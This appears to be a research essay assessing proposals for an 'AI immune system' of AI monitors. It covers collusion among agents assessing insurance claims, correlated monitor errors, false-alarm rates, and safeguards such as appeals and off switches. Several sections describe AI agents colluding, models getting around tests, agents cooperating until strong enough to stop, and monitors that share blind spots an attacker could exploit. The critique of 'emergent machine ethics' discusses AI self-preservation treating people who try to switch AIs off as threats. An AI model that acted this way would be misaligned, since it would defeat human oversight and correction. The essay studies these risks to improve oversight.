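Suppose an AI agent that assesses insurance claims starts to approve inflated repair bills and persuades other insurers' agents to join in. A sensor would compare the agent's recent behaviour with its usual behaviour. A guardian at the same company could restrict the agent within seconds. Because other companies' agents were involved, the case would go to a hub, whose nodes would vote on whether to isolate them all. The global layer would then send the pattern of misbehaviour to every region. Other components would keep a verified history of changes to each agent's code and automatically flag breaches of international agreements.

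The hubs need a voting method that works even when some nodes are compromised. According to zkSecurity's *Optimistic One-Vote-Round Finality in BFT Consensus*, most blockchains that rely on this kind of vote assume that no more than a third of the voters are malicious, and they need two rounds of voting. Some newer methods need only one round but assume that no more than a fifth are malicious. A hub that has to decide within three seconds may face the same choice between speed and safety. If 40 per cent of its nodes ran the same AI model, one input that fooled the model would compromise more nodes than either method can tolerate. The vote also ensures only that the honest nodes reach the same decision, which can still be wrong.

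The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter expects the whole process to take 15 to 30 seconds, but gives no measurements. The Chapter's *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now* estimates that errors can spread between agents to 50 or more systems in tens of seconds, while people notice after ten minutes and can act only after thirty minutes. If the number of affected systems grows exponentially from one and reaches 50 after 30 seconds, a response at 15 seconds would find about 7 affected systems instead of 50. Either response would be far better than a human one half an hour later.

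The roadmap gradually removes people from the decisions:

| Period | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | AI detects and recommends, and people decide |
| 2027–2032 | The system handles known threats itself, and people remain involved in new kinds of case |
| 2032–2035 | The system runs almost entirely by itself, and also watches for ethical deviation |

The Chapter proposes establishing trust in each phase before starting the next. It doesn't specify a test for whether trust has been established, such as a maximum number of wrongful shutdowns.

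### The Detection Challenge

The project's first experiment, a public contest called the Detection Challenge, covered only the first layer. The Chapter's plan had three stages, all involving conversations between AI agents that assess insurance claims. Participants would first look for open collusion, such as a suggestion to inflate a claim by 20 per cent and split the difference. Next they would look for collusion in code words, and finally for cartels of many agents.

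The contest that opened on 1 April 2026 was simpler. Participants had to label each conversation as harmful or harmless, according to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *AI Immune System* (2026). The organisers counted coordination as harmless if it benefited everyone involved, including people, so a program couldn't simply flag every agreement between agents. The three prizes totalled $3,000.

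The contest's host, bitgrit, published rules that banned commercial models and required each entry to run on one modest graphics processor. These limits make sense for a sensor that has to run cheaply in many places, but the contest couldn't show what the best available models would detect. Participants also had to sign a confidentiality agreement and delete the data afterwards, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the work.

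Entries closed on 31 May, and the organisers planned to name the winners on 30 June. Neither they nor bitgrit appears to have published any results. A perfect score would only have shown that a program can sort finished conversations that people had already labelled. The contest didn't test how quickly a system can respond, whether isolation works, or what happens when the agents know they are being watched.

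### The case for AI monitors

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that sufficiently advanced AI is in principle impossible to explain, predict or control fully. The Chapter accepts this but replies that many of his arguments assume a human monitor. It sorts them into three groups.

Some arguments depend on how slowly people read and react, so they don't apply to an AI monitor. Others depend on the gap in ability between the monitor and the monitored. The Chapter expects this gap to shrink, because designers can give monitors at least as much computing power as the agents they watch. The remaining arguments apply to any monitor. For instance, nobody can reliably predict a new ability before it appears, or rule out that an agent is cooperating only until it is strong enough to stop. For these, the Chapter claims only that an AI monitor would notice the change sooner and react faster.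 It compares this to the immune system, which can recognise a virus's molecules without understanding the virus's intentions.

The point about speed is right. Banks already use AI models to stop fraudulent card payments within milliseconds, which no human team could do. The second point depends on money, because somebody has to keep giving the monitors more computing power than the most capable agents have, including those that belong to rich companies and governments. On the third point, reacting quickly helps little when the first visible sign of trouble is the disaster itself.

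Replacing the monitor with AI also leaves people with a problem of trust. If advanced AI cannot be explained or predicted, neither can advanced AI monitors, yet people would depend on them to check whether everything else is safe. The Chapter acknowledges that Yampolskiy doubts AI monitors too, but proposes that they watch one another so that no single monitor has to be reliable.

### Are many monitors hard to deceive?

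The Chapter says that an agent might fool one monitor, but that fooling all of them at once becomes "exponentially more difficult" as their number grows. This is true if the monitors make independent mistakes. If each one misses a share m of attacks, n of them all miss the same attack with probability m<sup>n</sup>. Five monitors that each miss 20 per cent of attacks would together miss about 0.03 per cent (0.2<sup>5</sup>).

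Now suppose that the monitors have a blind spot in common, and that a share s of attacks falls into it. Every monitor misses those attacks. To keep each monitor's own miss rate at m, it must miss a smaller share of the remaining attacks,

q = (m − s) / (1 − s),

and the share that all n monitors miss is

s + (1 − s)q<sup>n</sup>.

With m = 20 per cent and s = 10 per cent, q is about 11 per cent:

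| Number of monitors | Attacks that all miss, if mistakes are independent | Attacks that all miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

Out of 10,000 attacks, five independent monitors would miss about 3, while five with the shared blind spot would miss about 1,000. With the blind spot, adding more monitors hardly helps after the third. Someone who tested the monitors one at a time would measure a 20 per cent miss rate in both cases and wouldn't see the difference.

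There is good evidence that AI models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they often choose the same wrong answer. The overlap was larger for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. It also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, which is a bad sign for a system in which similar agents police one another.

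Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect on groups of AI judges. The average correlation between the errors of their ten judges was 0.21, and as a result the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same answer. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, which is about 4.8 here. Even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

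Using a different type of AI may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared large language models with models built specifically to make decisions and found that the two kinds tended to make mistakes in the same places.

The results in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) are more mixed. Fifteen models answered questions, and their majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. A network that acted on any single alarm could therefore catch much more than one that waited for a majority, but it would also act on every monitor's false alarms. If each of five independent monitors wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions, such a network will act on 4.9 per cent of them. If the network waits for three of the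 five to agree, false alarms almost disappear, but it misses 5.8 per cent of attacks instead of 0.03 per cent, even if the monitors share no blind spot. ALIGN's AI Immune System relies on collective decisions in its upper layers, so the 0.03 per cent figure wouldn't apply there.

These studies used exam questions and judging tasks, and none tested monitors on hostile agents. An attacker who found a shared blind spot would exploit it, so the real figure could be worse than 10 per cent.

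Monitors are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different evidence. Five models that read the same activity log can all miss what the log leaves out. A better group might include one monitor that reads the log, one that checks payments against bank records, one that measures electricity use and a person who takes complaints from customers. The operators should also test the monitors together with planted attacks and publish the share of attacks that every monitor missed. Bitgrit could start by counting the harmful conversations in its contest that every leading entry got wrong.

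Some of the measures that Bernardi and colleagues recommend don't depend on detecting an attack. For example, a hospital's backup generator works even if every monitor failed to detect the attack on the electricity grid.

### Whose body is it?

Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genome, so a cell that dies to stop an infection helps copies of its genes survive. The members of a society don't share aims in this way. Companies compete, political parties want different laws, and a government may regard a journalist's source as a threat. A society therefore has to decide through politics what counts as self and what counts as nonself.

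Yamakawa conceded much of this in February 2026. He wrote that a body's immune system plainly serves its host, but that whom an immune system for AI society would serve, and how anyone would set its criteria, are open questions. He was also writing about a body made up of AI agents, and treated the effect of its survival on humanity as a separate question.

The subject had come up in July 2025, at a panel recorded in the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*. Kazuya Saginawa, the head of bitgrit, asked how a society of AIs with diverse beliefs could decide what counts as deviant. Yamakawa answered that disputes about facts should settle as evidence accumulates, while disputes about values need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist. That works for an agent that has miscalculated a dose. It is less helpful when an agent passes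 a company's internal documents to a newspaper, because everyone may agree on the facts and still disagree about whether to stop it.

#### Standards that emerge among AIs

The Chapter proposes "emergent machine ethics", in which standards arise from the interaction of many AIs, with some human influence, rather than being written by people alone. It argues that human standards are failing because AI models learn to recognise tests and get around them. It also argues that the emergent standards are likely to be stable, because every AI needs a stable society and its own survival to pursue any other goal. AIs can also copy information using almost no resources, so they should have less reason than animals to fight over them.

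This argument has several problems. Models cheating on tests shows that the tests are poor, not that the standards behind them are wrong. An emergent standard would also need tests, and models could cheat on those. Copying information takes little effort, but computing power and electricity are expensive, and AIs with different goals could well compete for them.

A stable standard can also be bad for everyone outside the group. A cartel is a form of cooperation that emerges because it benefits its members, at their customers' expense. The Detection Challenge was originally meant to find cartels, among other things. If agents across an industry came to treat price-fixing as normal cooperation, a monitor with emergent standards might flag the one agent that offered a discount.

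The appeal to self-preservation is the most worrying part. People need to be able to switch off an AI they no longer trust. A society of AIs whose standards rest on their own survival could classify anyone who tries as a threat, and ALIGN's AI Immune System is meant to act against dangerous people as well as dangerous agents. The danger would be greater if AIs also managed the most destructive technologies, as Yamakawa suggests friendly ones could in the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*.

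The Chapter says it can't guarantee that people will find the emergent standards acceptable, but it proposes work to improve the odds. People would first feed their values into AI society, and later prepare to adapt to the influence coming back from it. The Chapter describes this as groundwork rather than control, so people who object to the standards in 2035 would have no assured way to change them.

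#### Immunity as a political idea

Two European philosophers examined the politics of immunity about two decades before Nouri and Yamakawa made their proposals. Roberto Esposito, in *Immunitas* (2002), traces the word to ancient Roman law, where someone who was *immunis* was exempt from a duty or tax that others owed. Immunity therefore set a person apart from the community. Esposito accepts that a community can't survive without some protection of this kind, but argues that too much destroys the common life it should preserve.

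Jacques Derrida wrote about the "autoimmunity" of democracy in *Rogues* (2003). One of his examples is Algeria, where the authorities cancelled an election in 1992 because an Islamist party was about to win it. They suspended democracy to protect it from people who might have abolished it. Derrida didn't think democracy could rid itself of this danger, because it must allow people to criticise it and vote for its opponents.

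Neither philosopher provides evidence about how often a technical defence would go wrong, but both suggest questions to ask about one. Monitors would be immune in the Roman sense if they were allowed to read everyone's logs and stop anyone's agents, while nobody else was allowed to inspect or stop them. In Derrida's example, the people who declared the emergency also decided who the enemy was. A society could at least give those two decisions to different bodies.

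### Appeal, audit and an off switch

The need for safeguards depends on how much power a defence has. People can ignore Buterin's air testers. Nouri's models would operate under American law. Nouri asks for privacy protection and for experts to test the models by attacking them, but doesn't say how someone could challenge a wrong decision. ALIGN's AI Immune System would have the most power, and the Chapter describes neither a way to appeal nor an off switch. The system's responses rise with the severity of the threat, from dialogue to restriction, then isolation, and finally human judgement, so an agent could be isolated before anyone has reviewed its case.

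Suppose that on a Friday night the system isolates the agent that handles all of a small company's orders. The owner would need to know what the agent had done, which rule it had broken and whom to contact. The isolation could end automatically after a few hours unless a person renewed it. Someone who doesn't run the system should hear the appeal, and the company should receive compensation if the decision was wrong. It is unclear which court would have authority if the regional hub was in another country. The Chapter proposes hubs in politically diverse places, which protects the network from any one government but makes this problem worse.

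Auditors would need complete records and permission to run their own tests, with harmless agents as well as dangerous ones. Bomey and Sabin report that companies have proposed a framework for reporting incidents and preserving records, which would give investigators the equivalent of a flight recorder for AI agents. Bernardi and colleagues recommend outside scrutiny and legal protection for whistleblowers. Some auditors should be people who work without AI, because an auditor's AI model may miss the same things the monitors miss.

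Attackers would also want to use an off switch. Buterin proposed a mechanism for slowing down AI development that might help solve this problem. Large AI computers would contain a chip that lets them keep running only if three international bodies each sign an approval every week. If one body refused, all the machines would stop. Similarly, a monitoring network's power to isolate agents could lapse unless several bodies renewed it. Detection and alerts could continue without the signatures, so people could still respond by hand if an attacker blocked a renewal. Buterin would require at least one of the three bodies to have no military ties. For a network that can also act against people, at least one should be independent of governments as well.

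## When defence harms what it protects

A society needs appeals, audits and off switches because any defence will sometimes act wrongly. The immune system acts wrongly in at least four ways, each with a different cause, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

### Four ways an immune response causes disease

In autoimmunity, the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. One cause is failed tolerance. Children with IPEX, a rare inherited disease, lack working regulatory T cells, and their immune systems attack the gut, skin and pancreas, often within months of birth. Another cause is molecular mimicry, in which part of a microbe resembles part of the body. After a throat infection with streptococcus bacteria, some people make antibodies that also bind to proteins in the heart, which can permanently damage its valves.

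Failed tolerance has a close parallel in computing. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software wrongly identified a core Windows XP file as a virus and removed it, and many of the affected computers then restarted repeatedly. Testing the update on a clean copy of Windows XP could have caught the mistake, much as the thymus catches most T cells that react to the body's own tissues. Software that wrongly labels human writing as AI writing is closer to molecular mimicry, because the two can share surface features.

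An allergy is an immune response to something foreign but harmless. On first contact with a peanut protein, for instance, a person's B cells may make a type of antibody called IgE, which attaches to mast cells in the tissues. At the next contact, the protein binds to the IgE and the mast cells release histamine within minutes, which can narrow the airways and lower blood pressure dangerously. Similarly, the AI models that refused to read Hugging Face's attack logs were reacting to harmless material.

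In a cytokine storm, cytokines activate immune cells, which release more cytokines. If nothing stops the cycle, blood vessels leak and organs fail. In a London drug trial in 2006, six healthy volunteers received an antibody that activated T cells through CD28, the protein that normally receives the second signal. The antibody could do this without a matching antigen. All six volunteers became critically ill within a day, but they survived.

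The Welchia worm of 2003 is a fairly good technical match for an immune response that harms the body. It spread through the same Windows flaw as a harmful worm called Blaster, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Each computer it reached then searched for others to infect, and the traffic overloaded networks, including one belonging to the US Navy. Anyone who designs a cure that spreads between AI agents should expect the same problem.

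Chronic inflammation is an immune response that doesn't end. Immune cells can't digest asbestos fibres in the lungs, so they keep releasing signals that damage the surrounding tissue, and the damage attracts more immune cells.

Emergency powers can persist in a similar way. President Truman declared a national emergency in December 1950, during the Korean War. The fighting stopped in 1953, but the emergency stayed in force, and in 1963 the US government used it as a legal basis for restricting trade with Cuba. A Senate committee reported in 1973 that about 470 laws gave the president extra powers during an emergency. Congress did not end most of the powers that rested on old emergencies until 1978. Truman's declaration had also mentioned communism in general, so officials could argue that the threat remained. A vaguely described threat can keep a response going in this way. Nobody had to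 justify continuing the emergency, which is a different problem from the one in Derrida's Algerian example, which concerned who declares an emergency.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Even a defence with none of these faults will raise mostly false alarms if the threat it is meant to detect is rare, as the earlier example of a monitor for agents' actions showed. On a larger scale, suppose a service runs 10 million AI agent sessions a day, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest will raise 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms are right. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the service needs about 210 people working eight hours a day.

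If p is the share of sessions that are harmful, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless sessions that it flags, then

share of alarms that are right = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f].

With s at 99 per cent and f at 0.1 per cent, the result depends almost entirely on p:

| Harmful share | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
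| 1 in 10 | 99% |

The first row would hardly change if the detector also caught the one harmful session it misses. For half of the alarms in that row to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.001 per cent.

University coursework is closer to the last row. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) cites figures from Turnitin, which sells detection software, showing that 10 per cent of Australian submissions contained more than 80 per cent AI-written text. That figure includes the mistakes of Turnitin's detector. If it is roughly right, a detector as accurate as the one in the example would seldom be wrong when it flagged an essay, but for every million essays submitted it would still flag about 900 honest ones.

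### The CrowdStrike update

A defence can also do damage without raising a false alarm. Falcon, a program sold by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can detect nearly everything that happens on the computer and block malicious programs, but a fault there can crash the whole machine.

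On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Falcon security software new rules for detecting attacks that abuse the channels through which programs communicate. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition behind the rules listed 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules and the tests had accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon had never read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, which made Falcon read past the end of its list and crash Windows.

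The faulty file was timestamped 04:09 UTC and its replacement 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*. In those 78 minutes, the faulty file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024). Replacing the file didn't fix computers that had already crashed, and someone had to repair each one by hand.

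*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gives the best measurements of the harm. The team was already scanning US hospital networks from outside for signs of ransomware. On the day of the outage, it found disruption at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with usable data, or 34 per cent. It classed 239 of the 1,098 affected services as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. About 58 per cent of the outages it timed ended within six hours, and 8 per cent lasted more than two days. An outside scan can't show whether a hospital had a working backup, and the study didn't measure harm to patients.

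The harm from CrowdStrike's faulty Falcon file was more like harm from a contaminated batch of vaccine than autoimmunity in the strict sense, because Falcon hadn't mistaken anything for an attack. Better detection wouldn't have prevented it. The damage was so great because Falcon ran where a fault could stop the whole computer, and because CrowdStrike released the file to everyone at once.

### Software that mistakes people for AI

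Detectors of AI-written text sometimes mistake human writing for AI writing, and these errors harm individual writers. The best-known evidence is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-grade pupils. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays and 5 per cent of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays.

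Many of these detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each word is to a language model. AI text tends to have low perplexity, and so does the writing of people with a limited vocabulary. Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only the word choice. The false-positive rate for the TOEFL essays fell to 12 per cent after ChatGPT made them sound more like a native speaker's, and the rate for the American essays rose to 57 per cent after ChatGPT simplified them. Honest writers could therefore protect themselves by using AI, which the detectors were meant to discourage.

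The samples were small and the detectors are now old, but the finding still influences the debate. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a 2026 review, reports median false-positive rates across six experiments of 55.7 per cent for non-native writers and 3.2 per cent for native writers.

Newer tests show that the choice of detector matters enormously. According to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from the University of Chicago, open-source detectors misclassified up to 78 per cent of human text, while the commercial detector Pangram made almost no errors. Three tests from 2026 used writing from before ChatGPT, or from a time when hardly anyone could have used it:

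- Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company.
- Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, checked applications to an American master's programme.
- Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested 495 passages by bloggers, fiction writers and scientists.

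| Test | Detector | Wrongly flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Log-rank | 100% of manuscripts |
| | RoBERTa | 93.1% |
| | Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% |
| | Binoculars | 0.0% |
| Isley and colleagues | GPTZero | 0.8% of applicants |
| | Pangram | 0.3% of applicants |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 4% of passages |
| | GPTZero and Pangram | 0% |

Isley and colleagues also found no evidence that AI detectors wrongly flagged international applicants more often. The claim that detectors are biased against non-native writers is therefore out of date for at least two leading products, though it may still hold for others. Park's study left out the leading commercial detectors, and one of its co-authors works for the editing company.

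The good results have limits too. If a detector makes no mistakes in 495 independent passages, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, and Epoch AI's passages came from only 99 well-known authors. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, a student who submits 40 essays has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. The low rates for applicants also depend on strict settings. When Isley and colleagues also counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts, the false-positive rate for individual essays rose about tenfold. But strict settings let more AI text through. In Epoch AI's test, the detectors missed 10 to 18 per cent of AI passages that imitated a particular author.

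Park and colleagues provide further evidence that some detectors respond to style rather than to who wrote the text. Human editing reduced the share of manuscripts that the detector MAGE wrongly flagged from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent, but raised the share for Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent.

A detector's average accuracy can hide frequent errors on one group's writing. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that a single threshold produced very different false-positive rates for different kinds of text, and recommends separate tests for groups such as non-native writers. It also proposes withholding a verdict when the evidence is weak. That would help with short passages, since Chicago Booth reports that GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram all lost accuracy below 50 words. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the evidence that detectors misclassify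 autistic writers' work is still anecdotal.

### The Autoimmunity Rate of agent defences

Shen and colleagues proposed measuring this kind of error in AI agents with an Autoimmunity Rate, the share of harmless actions that a new defence blocks. A defence passes their test if the rate is below a chosen limit, typically 1 to 5 per cent, and the agent's reasoning remains about as consistent with its goal as before.

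Those limits are loose for an agent that takes many steps. If a defence blocks 1 per cent of harmless actions, each independently of the others, it will interrupt about 39 per cent of sessions with 50 harmless actions. At 5 per cent, it will interrupt 92 per cent. Defences that each pass the test can also block too much together, so Shen and colleagues apply the limit to some combinations as well. They admit that good methods for choosing the limit don't yet exist.

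Nobody appears to have published measurements of the Autoimmunity Rate under that name, but other researchers have measured much the same thing. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a set of defences wrongly filtered or scrutinised 5.7 per cent of legitimate retrievals. That would exceed even the loosest of Shen's usual limits, although the figure includes added scrutiny, which is milder than a block. As in molecular mimicry, most of the mistakes involved legitimate text that resembled instructions, such as technical documentation about system commands.

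*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compared several defences on AgentHarm, a benchmark that includes both harmful and harmless tasks. Undefended agents rarely refused the harmless ones, and every defence made refusals much more common. The paper combines the two goals in a single score. If B is the agent's score on harmless tasks and H its score on harmful ones, then

combined score = 2B(1 − H) / (B + 1 − H).

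An agent that refuses everything scores zero, so this score is a better target for developers than harm alone. However, it gives useful work and avoided harm equal weight, which may not be right for a bank or a power station.

### How bodies and institutions hold back

#### Independent restraint

In the early 1990s, many immunologists thought the thymus alone produced immune tolerance, until Shimon Sakaguchi found the first evidence of regulatory T cells in 1995. In 2001, Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell traced a severe autoimmune disease in mice to a gene they named Foxp3, and found that mutations in the human version cause the autoimmune disease IPEX. Two years later, Sakaguchi showed that Foxp3 governs the development of regulatory T cells, as Karolinska Institutet recounts.

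Regulatory T cells can remove B7 from dendritic cells, so other T cells no longer receive their second signal. Regulatory T cells also use up a growth signal that other T cells need. According to the health magazine POZ, they help end justified immune responses as well as mistaken ones. But they can restrain immune responses too much, and many tumours attract them, which protects the tumours from attack.

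Independent reviewers could do a similar job if they had their own access to the evidence and the power to halt a response, but most have less power. After the attacks of September 2001, the US National Security Agency began collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2014, an independent federal board reported finding no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The board could only recommend closing the programme, and collection continued for almost two more years.

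Appeals correct individual mistakes, but often slowly. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes internal documents from Australian Catholic University that recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI. The university says these figures are substantially overstated. It dismissed about a quarter of its referrals after investigation. The university took six months to clear one nursing student, who was applying for jobs during that time with "results withheld" on her transcript.

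The students had to prove their innocence, and staff asked some of them for notes and search histories. Plagiarism software shows the source that a student copied, but an AI detector gives only a score, so an accused student has nothing specific to rebut. The university did clear some innocent students on appeal, but a faster process that imposed no penalty before a decision would have prevented much of the harm.

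#### Responses that end by default

Most of the T cells that fight an infection die afterwards because they no longer receive enough stimulation, so the response ends by default. A defence with an expiry date also ends by default, so people must justify keeping it rather than removing it. Shen and colleagues give each shared "vaccine" an expiry time, after which agents stop using it unless someone renews it.

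Expiry dates have a mixed record in law. Since 1978, a US national emergency has lapsed after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than four decades. The president, who holds the emergency powers, can extend them by issuing a short notice, so the deadline imposes little restraint.

The phone-records programme ended differently. The law that the government relied on expired in June 2015, and Congress had to vote to restore it. By then a leak had revealed the programme and the board had found little benefit from it. Congress replaced the law with one that ended bulk collection. Two cases are not proof, but they suggest that an expiry date works better when someone other than the holder of the power must approve its renewal and has independent evidence about whether the power is useful.

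#### Protected sites

Inflammation that would heal without trouble in the skin could cause blindness in the eye. The eye therefore limits immune responses, partly with molecules that suppress or kill incoming immune cells. These limits can also let a microbe survive there. Doctors found live Ebola virus in one patient's eye weeks after it had disappeared from his blood.

The kernel could be a protected site in a computer. In November 2026, Microsoft released tools that let antivirus programs monitor Windows from outside the kernel, according to TecStudio's *Windows 11 vai permitir antivírus fora do kernel para reduzir telas azuis* (2026). *Microsoft cierra el kernel de Windows a los antivirus* (Maldonado, 2026) reports dates for moving several products, including Falcon. A fault outside the kernel will usually stop one program instead of the whole machine. It is too early for evidence on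 how well this works. The change may also have a drawback, since CrowdStrike argued in 2024 that a robust security product still needed the kernel for some functions.

#### Small beginnings

Most immune responses begin in one patch of tissue and the nearest lymph nodes, so a mistaken one does limited damage at first. Engineers can similarly send an update to a few computers and wait before sending it to more. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing its detection rules this way and let customers choose when to receive them.

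Nobody has run a controlled trial of staged rollouts in security, but the CrowdStrike case is a strong argument for them. The faulty rule caused a crash the next time Windows reported a certain kind of routine event, so the first crashes would have come quickly. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 per cent of customers' machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers might have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

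Waiting also leaves the remaining machines unprotected. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of the world's web traffic, was trying to protect its customers from a newly disclosed flaw in widely used web software. One of its changes caused an outage of about 25 minutes for customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of the traffic it served (Cloudflare, 2025). Cyber Daily's *Cloudflare's own goal* (2025) explains that the engineers had turned off an internal testing tool, and this change reached the whole network without a gradual rollout. Cloudflare has since started a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small" to prevent a repeat.

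Even in an emergency, a few minutes' trial on a small part of the network would probably have revealed the fault. The length of each stage should depend on how fast the attack is spreading and how soon a fault would show. A crash is obvious at once, but a rule that wrongly blocks payroll payments may go unnoticed until the end of the month.

### When fear of false alarms leaves a defence too weak

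Babies born without working T cells die of ordinary infections unless doctors treat them. Transplant patients take drugs to stop their immune systems from attacking the new organ, and these drugs raise their risk of infections and some cancers. The transplant patients are the more useful comparison because their immune systems are weakened deliberately, accepting one danger to avoid another.

Some universities have made a similar choice. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from a British think tank on higher education, reports that the University of Waterloo in Canada stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025 because it was unreliable and could lead to wrongful accusations. Curtin University in Australia followed in January 2026. HEPI presents both as examples to follow. The favourable tests of GPTZero and Pangram weaken the case for giving up on detection altogether,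 but they don't show that the universities were wrong, since they didn't include Turnitin.

Isley and colleagues studied a master's programme that banned AI-written essays but didn't screen for them. The ban had mostly stopped working by 2025, when GPTZero classed at least one essay from 56 per cent of applicants as mainly AI-written.

Admissions officers still suspected that some essays were written by AI. In an experiment, five officers judged a set of essays, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. Of the essays they thought were probably by AI, GPTZero had classed only 68 per cent that way. They also rated suspected essays lower, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. Removing a detector can therefore replace its results with less accurate human judgements that nobody records and no applicant can appeal.

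A university can also reduce its need for detection. The University of Sydney allows AI in some assessments but not others, so that staff can concentrate on checking what students have learned. A supervised exam keeps out unauthorised AI use without staff having to detect it, much as the skin keeps out pathogens without having to identify them.

### Choosing a threshold

Every detector needs a threshold, the level of suspicion at which it raises an alarm. Let C<sub>m</sub> be the cost of missing a harmful session and C<sub>f</sub> the cost of stopping a harmless one. If stopping a harmful session prevents all the harm, it makes sense to stop any session whose probability of being harmful is above

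C<sub>f</sub> / (C<sub>f</sub> + C<sub>m</sub>).

If a missed threat and a false alarm do equal harm, a defence should respond when the chance of a real threat is above 50 per cent. If a miss does 999 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle. People put up with alarms set off by burnt toast because missing a fire would be so much worse, and Nesse argues that the body often vomits or runs a fever needlessly for the same reason.

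The detector in the earlier example could have three settings. The table shows daily results for 10 million sessions with 100 harmful ones, counting each false alarm as 1 unit of cost:

| Setting | Missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 50 | If a miss costs 500 | If a miss costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 100 | 1,100 | 10,100 | 100,100 |
| Middle | 5 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 3,500 | 26,000 |
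| Sensitive | 1 | 10,000 | 10,050 | 10,500 | 15,000 |

A different setting is best in each of the last three columns. The sensitive setting catches 99 harmful sessions and raises 10,000 false alarms, so it is better than no detector once a miss does more harm than about 100 false alarms. But it catches only four more harmful sessions than the middle setting and raises 9,000 more false alarms, so switching to it is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than 2,250 false alarms. An operator who looks only at the sensitive setting's totals may therefore choose it when the middle one would be better.

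Making false alarms less harmful also changes the best setting. Suppose a miss does 500 units of harm, and an alarm delays a session for a minute instead of ending it, which reduces the harm of a false alarm to a tenth of a unit. A miss then does as much harm as 5,000 false alarms, and the sensitive setting becomes the best. A defence can therefore use a low threshold for a brief delay and a high one for a shutdown.

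This calculation adds up the harm to everyone, which may be unfair when a false alarm means accusing a particular person. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), the working paper behind the Chicago brief, lets an institution set a "policy cap" on one kind of error and then compare the detectors that stay within it. Only Pangram met a false-positive cap of 0.5 per cent without losing accuracy. A cap protects individuals even when a higher error rate would reduce the total harm, and it doesn't require anyone to put a number on the harm of a wrongful accusation. But someone still has to choose the cap, and a very low one will let more cheating through.

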